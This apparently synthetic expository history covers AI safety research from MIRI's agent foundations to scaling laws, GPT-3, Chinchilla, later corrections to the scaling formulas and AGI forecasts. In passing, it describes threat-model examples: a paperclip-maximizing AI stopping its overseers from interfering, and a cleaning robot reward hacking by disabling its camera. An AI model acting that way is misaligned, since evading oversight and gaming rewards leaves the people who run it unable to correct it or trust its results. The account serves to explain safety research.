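# How the scaling results of 2020 to 2022 changed AI safety research and AGI forecasts

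## AI safety research before GPT-3

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether through accidents or because a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Between 2020 and 2022, results on language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of a text, changed what people in the field expected and what many of them worked on. OpenAI published formulas for how such models improve with more computation, then introduced GPT-3, a model far larger than its predecessors. DeepMind revised the formulas in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla. How much these results explain what happened later depends partly on what the field was like before them, from about 2015 to 2019.

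Most of the worry before GPT-3 concerned systems that did not exist yet. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches humans across most cognitive work, though forecasters set different thresholds for it. A threat model is an account of how an AI system would come to cause serious harm. *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) retells the most famous one, which came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A superintelligent machine told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the Earth into a paperclip factory and stops its overseers from interfering, since interference would mean fewer paperclips. Asking for exactly one million paperclips and then a shutdown doesn't help much, because the machine can never be quite sure of its count, so it has a reason to keep building equipment to check it.

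### Agent foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 under another name, focused on idealised agents of this kind. Agent foundations is mathematical research on idealised reasoning and goal-directed agents, independent of any particular way of building AI. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out the programme. One of its topics was logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory assumes that anyone who knows exactly how a machine is built also knows what it will do. A real reasoner might have the full blueprint of a complicated ball-sorting machine and still not know which chute the ball will leave by, because working it out takes too long.

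One problem researchers studied was how an AI system could trust a more capable successor that it had built. The outcome would depend on how well the first system judged the second. It could not predict everything the successor would do, because then the successor would be no smarter than its parent. It would have to reason more abstractly, which Soares and Fallenstein call Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An article titled *Vingean reflection* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers could not foresee its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they understood how it searched the tree of possible games, which gave them good grounds to expect it to play for a win.

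A toy version replaces judgement with proof. Let T be a system of axioms that includes arithmetic, and write □φ for "T contains a proof of φ". The successor takes an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is safe. The parent also reasons in T. It can establish that every action *a* the successor takes will satisfy □Safe(*a*), and it would like to conclude Safe(*a*). That last step looks harmless, but a theorem of the logician Martin Löb blocks it:

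1. Assume that T proves □φ → φ for some statement φ.
2. A standard construction gives a sentence L that T proves equivalent to "□L → φ".
3. T can reason about its own proofs. From □L it derives both □(□L → φ) and □□L, and from those two it derives □φ.
4. Together with the assumption, this gives □L → φ. But that is just L, so T has proved L.
5. Having proved L, T can also prove □L, and step 4 then yields φ.

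So T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only where it already proves φ. If it could prove this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including the false ones. A parent with stronger axioms can trust a child with weaker ones, but then each generation has to reason in a weaker system than the last, which is a poor basis for self-improvement. Soares and Fallenstein call this the Löbian obstacle. They report partial solutions in toy models and find that much of the difficulty remains in early attempts to replace proof with probability.

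Nobody at MIRI expected a real AI to run on proofs in arithmetic, but they started there because they thought researchers needed an idealized solution before they could understand practical ones. Chess had followed this order. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows by necessity from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described perfect play as a search through a tree of moves. No computer can search the whole tree, but a programmer who knows the idea can say what a practical shortcut is approximating and why it ought to work. Soares and Fallenstein thought that general intelligence still lacked a comparable description. They conceded that engineers often manage without having the theory first, but argued that a mistake with a smarter-than-human system might leave nobody in a position to correct it.

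Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) didn't trust testing to make up for missing theory. In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, and the resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. A simulation without radio physics would never have revealed this behavior. Writing for MIRI in 2015, Nate Soares proposed a thought experiment to help identify the missing theory. He argued that even with a computer the size of Jupiter, nobody could write a program to pursue the simple goal of filling the universe with diamond. The known brute-force methods use each hypothesis about the world only to generate predictions, but the program would also need to identify which parts of a hypothesis represent carbon atoms.

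Some people had doubts from the start. In an October 2013 conversation published by MIRI (2014), Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, said that the institute's strategy often baffled him, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, responding to *MIRI’s technical research agenda*, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before developing the capability. The commenter thought the two would have to evolve together, and had found even a primitive prototype a great help in thinking about safety.

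### The case for working with known methods

Paul Christiano, who had written a technical report on logical uncertainty for MIRI in 2014, argued for a different priority in November 2016. He called it prosaic alignment, meaning research on aligning AGI built with known machine-learning methods, without new insight into the nature of intelligence. Aligning a system means getting it to reliably pursue what its operators intend. Christiano put the chance that AGI would arrive this way at more than 10%. This was a modest probability, but he thought that such AGI might come within 10 to 20 years, and that alignment work was worth perhaps ten times as much in a world with so little time. He also expected the engineers who built such a system to learn little that would make it easier to align, so he saw no point in waiting for them.

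Some at MIRI replied that aligning a system nobody understands is probably infeasible. Christiano answered that nobody had an argument nearly rigorous enough to rule out every method anyone might ever think of. If the pessimists were right, strong evidence for their view would be valuable, since it would give AI developers a reason to coordinate on some other path.

*What just happened?*, a critical history by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, calls Christiano's essays the main intellectual influence behind the change in outlook, and judges that events have supported his guess about how AGI would be built. But it criticizes him for contrasting prosaic alignment with "understanding intelligence", as if a theory of intelligence were useful only for building an AGI from scratch. It says this left out the possibility of using such a theory to align a neural network built without one.

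*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) came out five months before Christiano's essay, and Christiano was one of its six authors. It set superintelligence aside, arguing that "one need not invoke these extreme scenarios to productively discuss accidents," and described problems that machine-learning researchers could start on at once. Its running example is an office cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room (a negative side effect), or switch off its own camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It should treat a stray phone differently from a stray sweet wrapper, even though people don't have time to judge every object it picks up. The paper calls this difficulty scalable oversight, a term that later came to cover methods for supervising AI on tasks that humans cannot judge reliably unaided. The last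 two problems concern learning: the robot should not discover by trial and error that wet mops are dangerous near electrical sockets, and it should notice when habits learned in a factory don't suit an office.

Even a simple case like the vase is hard to solve. Penalising any change from the room's initial state would give the robot a reason to stop everyone else from changing the room too. It would be better to compare the outcome with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, but doing nothing is a bad baseline for a robot halfway through carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues also consider using a measure from information theory to penalise the robot's influence over its surroundings, but a button that cuts power to a million homes would count as only one bit of influence.

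They described MIRI's work as being "at a more philosophical level" and their own as empirical. Others soon built on the list. They had asked for collections of toy environments in which careless agents fail. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which calls their paper a landmark, describes one such collection, the AI Safety Gridworlds. One of its tasks is to cross a grid without doing anything irreversible. By 2018 Pedro Ortega and Vishal Maini had a broader scheme that sorted safety problems into specification, robustness and assurance. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) illustrates specification problems with a robot vacuum that earns reward for collecting dirt, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt again.

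### Learning from human preferences

The experiment with the longest afterlife came out in June 2017, from a joint team at OpenAI and DeepMind. In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Somebody has to write the reward function, and for a task like scrambling an egg nobody knows how. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had the agent learn the reward from people instead. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, fits those choices on the assumption that

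P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip. A lead of one point for clip 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the person prefers it. The agent trains against the predictor, its new behaviour supplies new clips, and the person's answers correct the predictor while training goes on. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF): training a model against a learned predictor of human preferences.

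Christiano and colleagues tested learning from human comparisons on simulated robots and seven Atari games. With 700 comparisons, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. The games were harder, and in Qbert the agent never got past the first level. In the driving game Enduro, however, human feedback beat the baseline because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. The best-remembered demonstration was a one-legged simulated robot that learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, without a written definition of a backflip and with less than an hour of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in human labour at the US minimum wage.

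They also found a failure that belongs on the 2016 list. In one set of tests, a program stood in for the human judges and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. When the program gave all its comparisons at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of that reward. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so the rallies went on forever.

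In 2018, Borja Ibarz and co-workers extended this approach by having the agent start from human demonstrations before any comparisons, according to *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019). *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) turned the approach into a research direction, with the stated aim of creating agents that behave as their users intend.

MIRI had also moved toward machine learning. According to its *New paper* (2016), about half of the team's research time from July of that year would go to a new agenda on machine-learning systems, which Taylor et al. (2016) divide into eight areas. The older agenda was named "agent foundations" that month to distinguish it from the new one, according to an update to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The theoretical work continued, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys what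 was still missing from a theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

Burden et al. place the growth of empirical safety work after 2014 and connect it with the success of deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. *What just happened?* puts the start of the move from mathematics to experiment at around the founding of OpenAI in December 2015. Either way, safety researchers were running machine-learning experiments several years before the first scaling-law paper of 2020, so that paper cannot have started the move. It could still have changed which systems people experimented on and how urgent the work seemed.

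### What researchers expected

The field was so small that the same people worked in several parts of it. Christiano wrote for MIRI, then co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, then led the preference experiments. Amodei was present for the 2013 argument about MIRI's strategy and later co-wrote both *Concrete Problems* and the paper on the preference experiments. Soares and Fallenstein described their own problems as "certainly not very crowded".

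Judging by what they published, most safety researchers pictured AGI either as a reinforcement-learning agent or as something whose design nobody could yet guess. Soares declined to predict which type of AI software would lead to AGI or when it would arrive. Christiano thought a prosaic AGI would most likely come from reinforcement learning, since the other known frameworks would need new ideas to exceed human performance. Amodei and colleagues listed the promise of reinforcement learning first among the trends that made safety more pressing, and thought systems that only give people recommendations had fairly limited potential for harm. Their paper mentions language models as programs that might produce offensive text. In Katja Grace's 2016 survey, machine-learning researchers gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2025.

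A few people already expected scale alone to be enough. *What just happened?* reports that around 2018 Amodei wrote a long document, never released, arguing for what he called the "big blob of compute". It also describes, from one person's memory, a 2019 talk to DeepMind's safety team in which Jan Leike argued on similar grounds that AGI might be about six years away. By the same recollection, almost nobody else at DeepMind had much sympathy for the idea, apart from Shane Legg, one of the company's founders.

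## What the scaling papers measured

In January 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which was directly relevant to Amodei's "big blob of compute". They trained language models of very different sizes and measured how well each one predicted text. Amodei guided the project, and the team thanked Paul Christiano, among others, for comments.

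A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its loss measures its average error over a large sample of text, where the error on each token is the natural logarithm, without the minus sign, of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came. A lower loss means better predictions. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training, which is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out how to adjust the network afterwards takes about four.

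### The first formulas

Kaplan and colleagues mostly used transformers, the network design behind GPT-3 and its successors. Their smallest had 768 parameters and their largest 1.5 billion, leaving out the parameters that store the vocabulary, a choice that caused trouble later. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, about 23 billion tokens of it. The team varied model size, the amount of text, the shape of the network and the length of training, and fitted a curve to each set of results. A scaling law is a fitted formula of this kind, which predicts a model's loss from its parameters (N), its training tokens (D) or its training compute (C). They found three:

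- with plenty of text and a limited model, L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076;
- with a large model and limited text, L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095;
- with limited compute, spent as well as possible, L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050, where C is in petaflop/s-days, units of 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

The exponents are small, so improvement is slow. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%, doubling the text by about 6% and doubling the compute by about 3%. At that rate, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute. But the compute law held over eight orders of magnitude, and the team saw no sign of it weakening at the largest scales. The network's shape hardly mattered compared with scale. A network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one of similar size.

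Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a compute budget C, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the best amount of text only as C^0.27. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. They wrote, "Big models may be more important than big data." They also advised stopping training while the loss was still about 10% above its eventual value, and estimated that this used 65% less compute than researchers typically used to reach the same loss.

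That advice seems odd given that the exponent for data is the larger one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that a larger model gets more out of each token, so it reaches a given loss with less text and fewer training steps. The first two laws describe what happens when one resource is scarce and the other is abundant, so they don't show how to divide a budget between the two.

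Kaplan and colleagues had no theory of why the laws held, and admitted that this made it hard to know when to trust them. They did work out where the laws had to fail. If developers increased the training text at the slow rate recommended in the paper, the compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allowed. The two predictions crossed at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days and a trillion parameters, though either figure could be off by a factor of ten. Kaplan and colleagues described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher was trained with about 6,700 petaflop/s-days of compute.

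Joel Hestness and co-workers had already fitted power laws to several kinds of neural network in 2017, and concluded that data should grow *faster* than model size.

### Images, video and mathematics

A pattern in Reddit-linked web pages might have been a fact about language. To find out, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers to predict the next piece of an image, a video, an image with its caption, or a computer-generated mathematics problem. The same kind of curve fitted all of them once they added a constant:

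L = L∞ + (C₀ / C)^α

L∞ is the irreducible loss. It stands for the randomness in the data, which even a perfect model could not predict. The rest is the part that more compute can remove. The exponent α was 0.19 for tiny 8 × 8 images, 0.10 for 32 × 32 images, 0.14 for video and 0.17 for mathematics. (These aren't directly comparable with the 0.050 for language, because that formula has no constant. Henighan and colleagues could not yet estimate one, even with data from the largest language models.)

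They also found that the best model size grew as roughly C^0.7 for every kind of data. This supported the advice to favour size over data, but less strongly than it seemed at the time, because the teams and their methods overlapped and the exponent for text turned out to be nearer 0.5.

Henighan and colleagues also examined how well the loss predicts performance on other tasks. When they retrained the image models to classify photographs, larger models kept getting better at it even where the original loss had almost stopped falling. A tiny improvement in prediction could evidently carry a lot of information about what a picture shows. The mathematics results were less encouraging. On problems harder than those in training, a model's score depended almost entirely on how well it did on the familiar kind. Larger models did better on both kinds, but among models that did equally well on familiar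 problems, the larger ones did no better on the harder ones.

### GPT-3

OpenAI had meanwhile tested the language formula at a much larger scale. In May 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced GPT-3, the largest of eight models with 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each trained on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type, and the loss stayed close to the power law for another two orders of magnitude of compute.

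"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" is known mainly for showing that GPT-3 could perform a task from examples in its input. Language models were usually fine-tuned for a task, meaning they were trained further on thousands of examples of it. Brown and colleagues left the model unchanged and put the examples, usually between 10 and 100, in the text it was given. After a few English words with their French translations, GPT-3 would translate the next word. They called this few-shot learning, and larger models were better at it. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points and raised GPT-3's by about 10, to 86.4%. The previous best was 68%. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 71.2%, ahead of a fine-tuned system that could look things up in 21 million documents.

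Arithmetic showed the sharpest difference between model sizes. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit sums right about half the time and scored less than 10% on everything harder. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of three-digit ones. GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. A search of the training data found only 17 of the 2,000 three-digit additions in the test, and the wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one.

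Other results were poor. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and none of the eight models could restore a word spelled backwards. On several standard tests, GPT-3 scored below smaller fine-tuned models. Yet people found its writing hard to distinguish from human writing. Brown and colleagues asked about 80 Americans per model to tell short machine-written news articles from real ones. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest model and 52% of the time with GPT-3, barely better than guessing.

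Nobody could have predicted these abilities from the loss curve. The loss is an average over all tokens, and sums make up very little of the web, so a model can learn to add while the average hardly changes. Kaplan and colleagues had warned in January that smooth improvement in the loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability". Researchers still argue about how sudden such changes are. OpenAI could predict GPT-3's loss fairly well in advance, but had to test the model to find out what it could do.

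According to *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, many readers at first thought it absurd to train GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger than GPT-2, for moderate gains on benchmarks. Opinion changed over the next six months as people tried the model for themselves. Gwern is not a neutral source, having argued in 2020 for the scaling hypothesis, the claim that enlarging known neural-network methods is enough, or nearly enough, to reach general intelligence. GPT-3 was evidence for the hypothesis, but a power law in prediction error doesn't show what level of error, if any, corresponds to general intelligence.

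### Chinchilla

Over the next two years developers followed the advice and built larger models without adding much training text. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, and a model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion, but both trained on about as many tokens as GPT-3. In March 2022 a DeepMind team challenged the advice in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022). The team trained more than 400 models, most with over 500 million parameters, and used three methods to find the best model size for a given amount of compute.

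1. They trained each size of model for four different lengths of time. For every level of compute, they picked out the run with the lowest loss. The best size grew as C^0.50 and the best amount of text as C^0.50.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and spent each one on models of many sizes, so that the larger models saw less text. Plotting loss against size gives a valley for each budget, and the bottom of the valley is the best size. The exponents were 0.49 and 0.51.
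3. They fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β. This gave 0.46 and 0.54.

All three methods imply that model size and training data should grow at about the same rate. The first pairs a model of 1 billion parameters with 20.2 billion tokens and one of 67 billion with 1.5 trillion. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from these ratios. Training compute is about 6ND operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, so the rule makes it 120N². GPT-3's budget was about 3.15 × 10²³ operations, which OpenAI should have spent on about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. It instead used 175 billion parameters and fewer than two tokens per parameter.

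The formula in the third method divides the loss into parts. E is the irreducible loss, A/N^α is the cost of having a finite model, and B/D^β is the cost of finite training. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They then tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its data. Putting both models into the formula shows why they expected it to win:

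| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (D) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6ND) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Cost of finite size, 406.4/N^0.34 | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Cost of finite data, 410.7/D^0.28 | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Gopher's limited text adds nearly five times as much to its loss as its limited size does. Chinchilla shifts compute from size to text, so its smaller size adds 0.03 to the loss while its additional text removes 0.09. The slight difference in compute between the models doesn't explain the result, because cutting Chinchilla's text to 1.2 trillion tokens to equalize compute still gives a loss of 1.94.

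A gap of 0.06 means that Chinchilla typically gives the right token a probability about 6% higher than Gopher does (14.4% instead of 13.6%, for example). The differences on benchmarks were larger. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. On 62 tasks from another collection, BIG-bench, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%. Chinchilla also needed only about a quarter as much compute to run as Gopher.

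The comparison is imperfect because Chinchilla also had a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters), and DeepMind kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. Both changes improved smaller models in side experiments. Hoffmann and colleagues also acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at that scale. The case for equal growth rests more on the 400 smaller models and the agreement between the three methods than on Chinchilla's better results.

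### Why the formulas disagreed

Two laboratories had studied the same question and found exponents of 0.73 and 0.50. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for every run, so any model they evaluated partway through had not yet trained at a lower rate. This was a reasonable guess, and it was the only explanation anyone offered for two years.

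It turned out to be mostly wrong. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the OpenAI result on two sets of web text, then changed the setup one step at a time, over more than 900 training runs. The table gives the exponent for model size after each step.

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 setup | 0.864 | 0.835 |
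| Count the output layer's compute | 0.699 | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warmup | 0.603 | 0.602 |
| Fit the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.574 | 0.571 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.517 | 0.497 |

(The starting figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues first measured 0.88 and then applied a correction for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between adjustments.)

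The largest single correction concerns how the 2020 paper counted model size and compute. It left out the output layer, which turns a model's internal state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The omission makes little difference for large models, but in the smallest models Porian and colleagues trained, this layer accounted for about 90% of the compute. Leaving it out understates the size and compute of small models by the same factor, which makes the best model size appear to grow more steeply with compute than it does.

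Warmup is the opening stretch of training, during which the learning rate rises from near zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup, about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model size. Small models should have finished training before warmup ended, so they needed extra text to get past it. This inflated the amount of text needed at small scale and made that amount seem to grow slowly as models got larger. The last step fixes a similar problem, in which using one large batch size for all models gave the small ones only a few hundred adjustments each. Fitting the learning-rate decay to each run, as DeepMind had suggested, closed very little of the gap, and the final row matches Chinchilla without any decay.

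Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar answer by taking Chinchilla's formula as true and asking what a researcher would have found by working at OpenAI's 2020 scale and leaving out the vocabulary parameters, as OpenAI did. Those parameters make up about half of a model that has 10 million others, but a negligible share of a very large one. Pearce and Song simulated training curves for 20 models in the 2020 size range, left out the vocabulary parameters, and fitted a new power law with an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. They then trained five tiny models to check, and got an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the vocabulary.

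Pearce and Song attribute most of the gap to counting, but Porian and colleagues attribute less than half of it to counting and the rest to training settings. The two teams used different models and counted slightly different things, so both may be right about their own setups. Both papers are strong evidence that the lower exponent is the better guide for large models.

A more dramatic version of the story spread on Chinese social media in the summer of 2026, claiming that a bug at OpenAI had wasted a trillion dollars of compute. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) traces the word "bug" to a blog post by Diogo Almeida, who worked on language-model training at OpenAI at the time of the original paper. Almeida says he missed the problem too, and asks only for a corrective note. There was no fraud, but Pearce and Song write that developers used "vast amounts of compute" inefficiently while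 they followed the 2020 advice.

Chinchilla's own numbers needed correcting as well. The third method's results differed slightly from those of the other two and pointed to smaller models. For Gopher's budget, it gave about 40 billion parameters, while the first method gave 67 billion. Its uncertainty range, from 0.454 to 0.455, was also suspiciously narrow. A team at the research group Epoch AI reconstructed part of the data, refitted the formula, and disputed that range in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). One of the DeepMind researchers then told them that the fitting program had averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them. This made the numbers so small that the program stopped before it had found the best fit.

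Epoch's constants are E = 1.817, A = 482.0, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. With these values, the best model for Gopher's compute budget has about 72 billion parameters, almost exactly the size DeepMind chose for Chinchilla. The predicted losses are 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, less than half the gap that the published formula gives. The correction therefore strengthens the case for the 20-to-1 rule but reduces the predicted increase in loss from departing from it.

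Later work has not overturned the rule. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the main results hold even with sizeable deliberate errors in the models' parameter counts. The exact formula is less certain. *Skaling* (2026) uses Chinchilla's exponents but combines model size and data the way the 2020 paper did. In one large set of runs, this hybrid had about a third of Chinchilla's error when predicting the loss of larger models, though the two had nearly equal errors on the furthest extrapolations.

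By then developers had good reasons to break the rule anyway, because it minimizes loss for a given training budget and ignores the cost of running the model once millions of people are using it. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* points out that extra training is worthwhile if it makes a small model good enough to use in place of a large one.

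### Behaviour, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

None of these formulas has a term for how a model tends to behave. A model achieves low loss on web text by predicting kind and cruel passages equally well wherever each is likely to occur. In one small check of this, Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 pieces of text from Chinchilla, scored their toxicity with an automatic classifier, and compared the scores with Gopher's. Chinchilla averaged 0.087 and Gopher 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, a negligible difference despite Chinchilla's lower loss. Toxicity is only one kind of behaviour, and classifying isolated pieces of text can't show whether a model would pursue a goal or deceive anyone. For the questions that MIRI and Christiano had been asking, a scaling law helps estimate how good a predictor will become, but not what goals it will be trained or used to pursue.

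The laws also cover only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, companies have put much more effort into a later stage. They give the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding tasks, and use reinforcement learning to reward correct solutions. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers can therefore also scale the compute they use for reinforcement learning and the compute the model uses to reason about each question.

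In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued that reinforcement learning scales badly. He used two charts that OpenAI had published with o1, its first reasoning model. They plot accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, against the compute used for reinforcement learning and for thinking, on a logarithmic scale. The line for reinforcement learning is about half as steep as the line for thinking time. Letting a model think 100 times longer typically raises its score from around 20% to around 80%, and Ord inferred that the same rise would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. He checked this against o1's successor, o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning. His rule implied that o1 would need to think about three times longer to match o3, which was consistent with OpenAI's charts.

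Ord then converted this into generations of GPT models. Each of the early generations, up to GPT-4, used about 100 times as much compute for text prediction as the one before. Earlier estimates were that matching such a jump would take about 1,000 times more thinking. By Ord's conversion, it would take a million times more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is less efficient partly because a model learning to predict text gets feedback on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right.

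Early on, this mattered little because reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training, so companies could multiply it by ten with little effect on the total. But judging by a chart from xAI, the company's Grok 4 model, released in July 2025, used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for text prediction. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive. Ord concluded that the cheap gains were nearly over, and that progress from added compute would depend increasingly on longer thinking. Unlike training, which a company pays for once, longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer.

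The evidence for the exchange rate is weaker than the evidence behind Chinchilla. Ord read slopes off company charts with no numbers on the compute axis, and most of those charts cover a single competition. The comparison with GPT generations also multiplies several rough estimates. His general point, that reinforcement learning needs far more compute for each step of improvement, is more believable than the figure of a million.

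Models kept improving quickly through 2026, especially at mathematics and long programming tasks. This counts more against Ord's expectation of slower progress than against his exchange rate. He compared ways of using compute with methods held fixed, but companies can also find better training methods, choose more useful problems, or pay for longer thinking. A new model's test scores reflect all of these. Separating their effects would take experiments like the ones Porian and colleagues ran on the older laws, changing one thing at a time and measuring again.

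## Turning compute trends into AGI forecasts

To get from a scaling law to a date for AGI, a forecaster must estimate how low the loss must fall or how much compute would be enough. In the months after GPT-3 came out, Gwern argued in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that simply predicting text would lead to general intelligence if developers scaled it up far enough. Gwern had been a sceptic in 2004, when such talk "smacked of numerology".

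### From better prediction to general intelligence

Gwern's argument tracks how a model's error falls during training. The error is measured in bits per character, which is the loss with base-2 logarithms and characters instead of tokens. A model that knows nothing has an error of 8 bits. The error falls to about 5 bits once the model has learned that "e" is more common than "z", and to 3 or 4 once it can spell. Learning which words occur together takes it below 3, and at about 2 the model's sentences begin to make sense. After that the error falls very little, even though the model is learning harder things. For example, in a sentence where Janelle eats ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things, always picking the right pronoun instead of guessing lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character.

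People can predict text with a loss of about 0.7 bits per character. Gwern argued that to match them, a model would have to learn everything it still got wrong, such as that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt, that a character who died ten sentences ago is still dead, and what each of a dozen scheming dinner guests wants. No simple shortcut predicts such passages well. A model that predicted them as well as a person does could replace people in any job that consists of writing text. The scaling curves had not levelled off yet, so more compute ought to produce one.

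Gwern, who compared this argument to a magic trick, had never found it fully convincing and listed ways it could have failed. There might not have been enough text to teach the subtle lessons. The models might have had to be impossibly large, or their design might have limited how good they could get. Or a model might have gone on absorbing facts and surface patterns without ever learning to reason. Another weakness, which more compute doesn't fix, is that loss is an average. A model with an encyclopaedic memory could match a person's score while reasoning much worse, because it would make up the difference by predicting names and dates better.

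Gwern also tried to estimate how far there was to go, but mixed up units. The essay compares a loss of about 3.3 for GPT-2, measured in base-2 logarithms, with 1.73 for GPT-3, measured in natural logarithms, which makes the loss appear to halve. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss is 2.3, so the drop is a quarter. Gwern then extended GPT-3's power law to a thousand times more compute and got 1.24. That is well below 1.69, the loss that Hoffmann and colleagues later judged irreducible, though they used different text and the two numbers aren't strictly comparable. Gwern wrote "I don't know" about what a model could do at a loss of 1.24, and knew of nobody else who did.

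### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, looked to biology for the missing threshold, with help from Paul Christiano. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that her 2020 draft report treats compute as the main bottleneck, so the question of when AI will be powerful enough becomes when someone will be able to afford the training run. She was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review by the blogger Scott Alexander on Astral Codex Ten, notes that this would probably take a system about as smart as a person.

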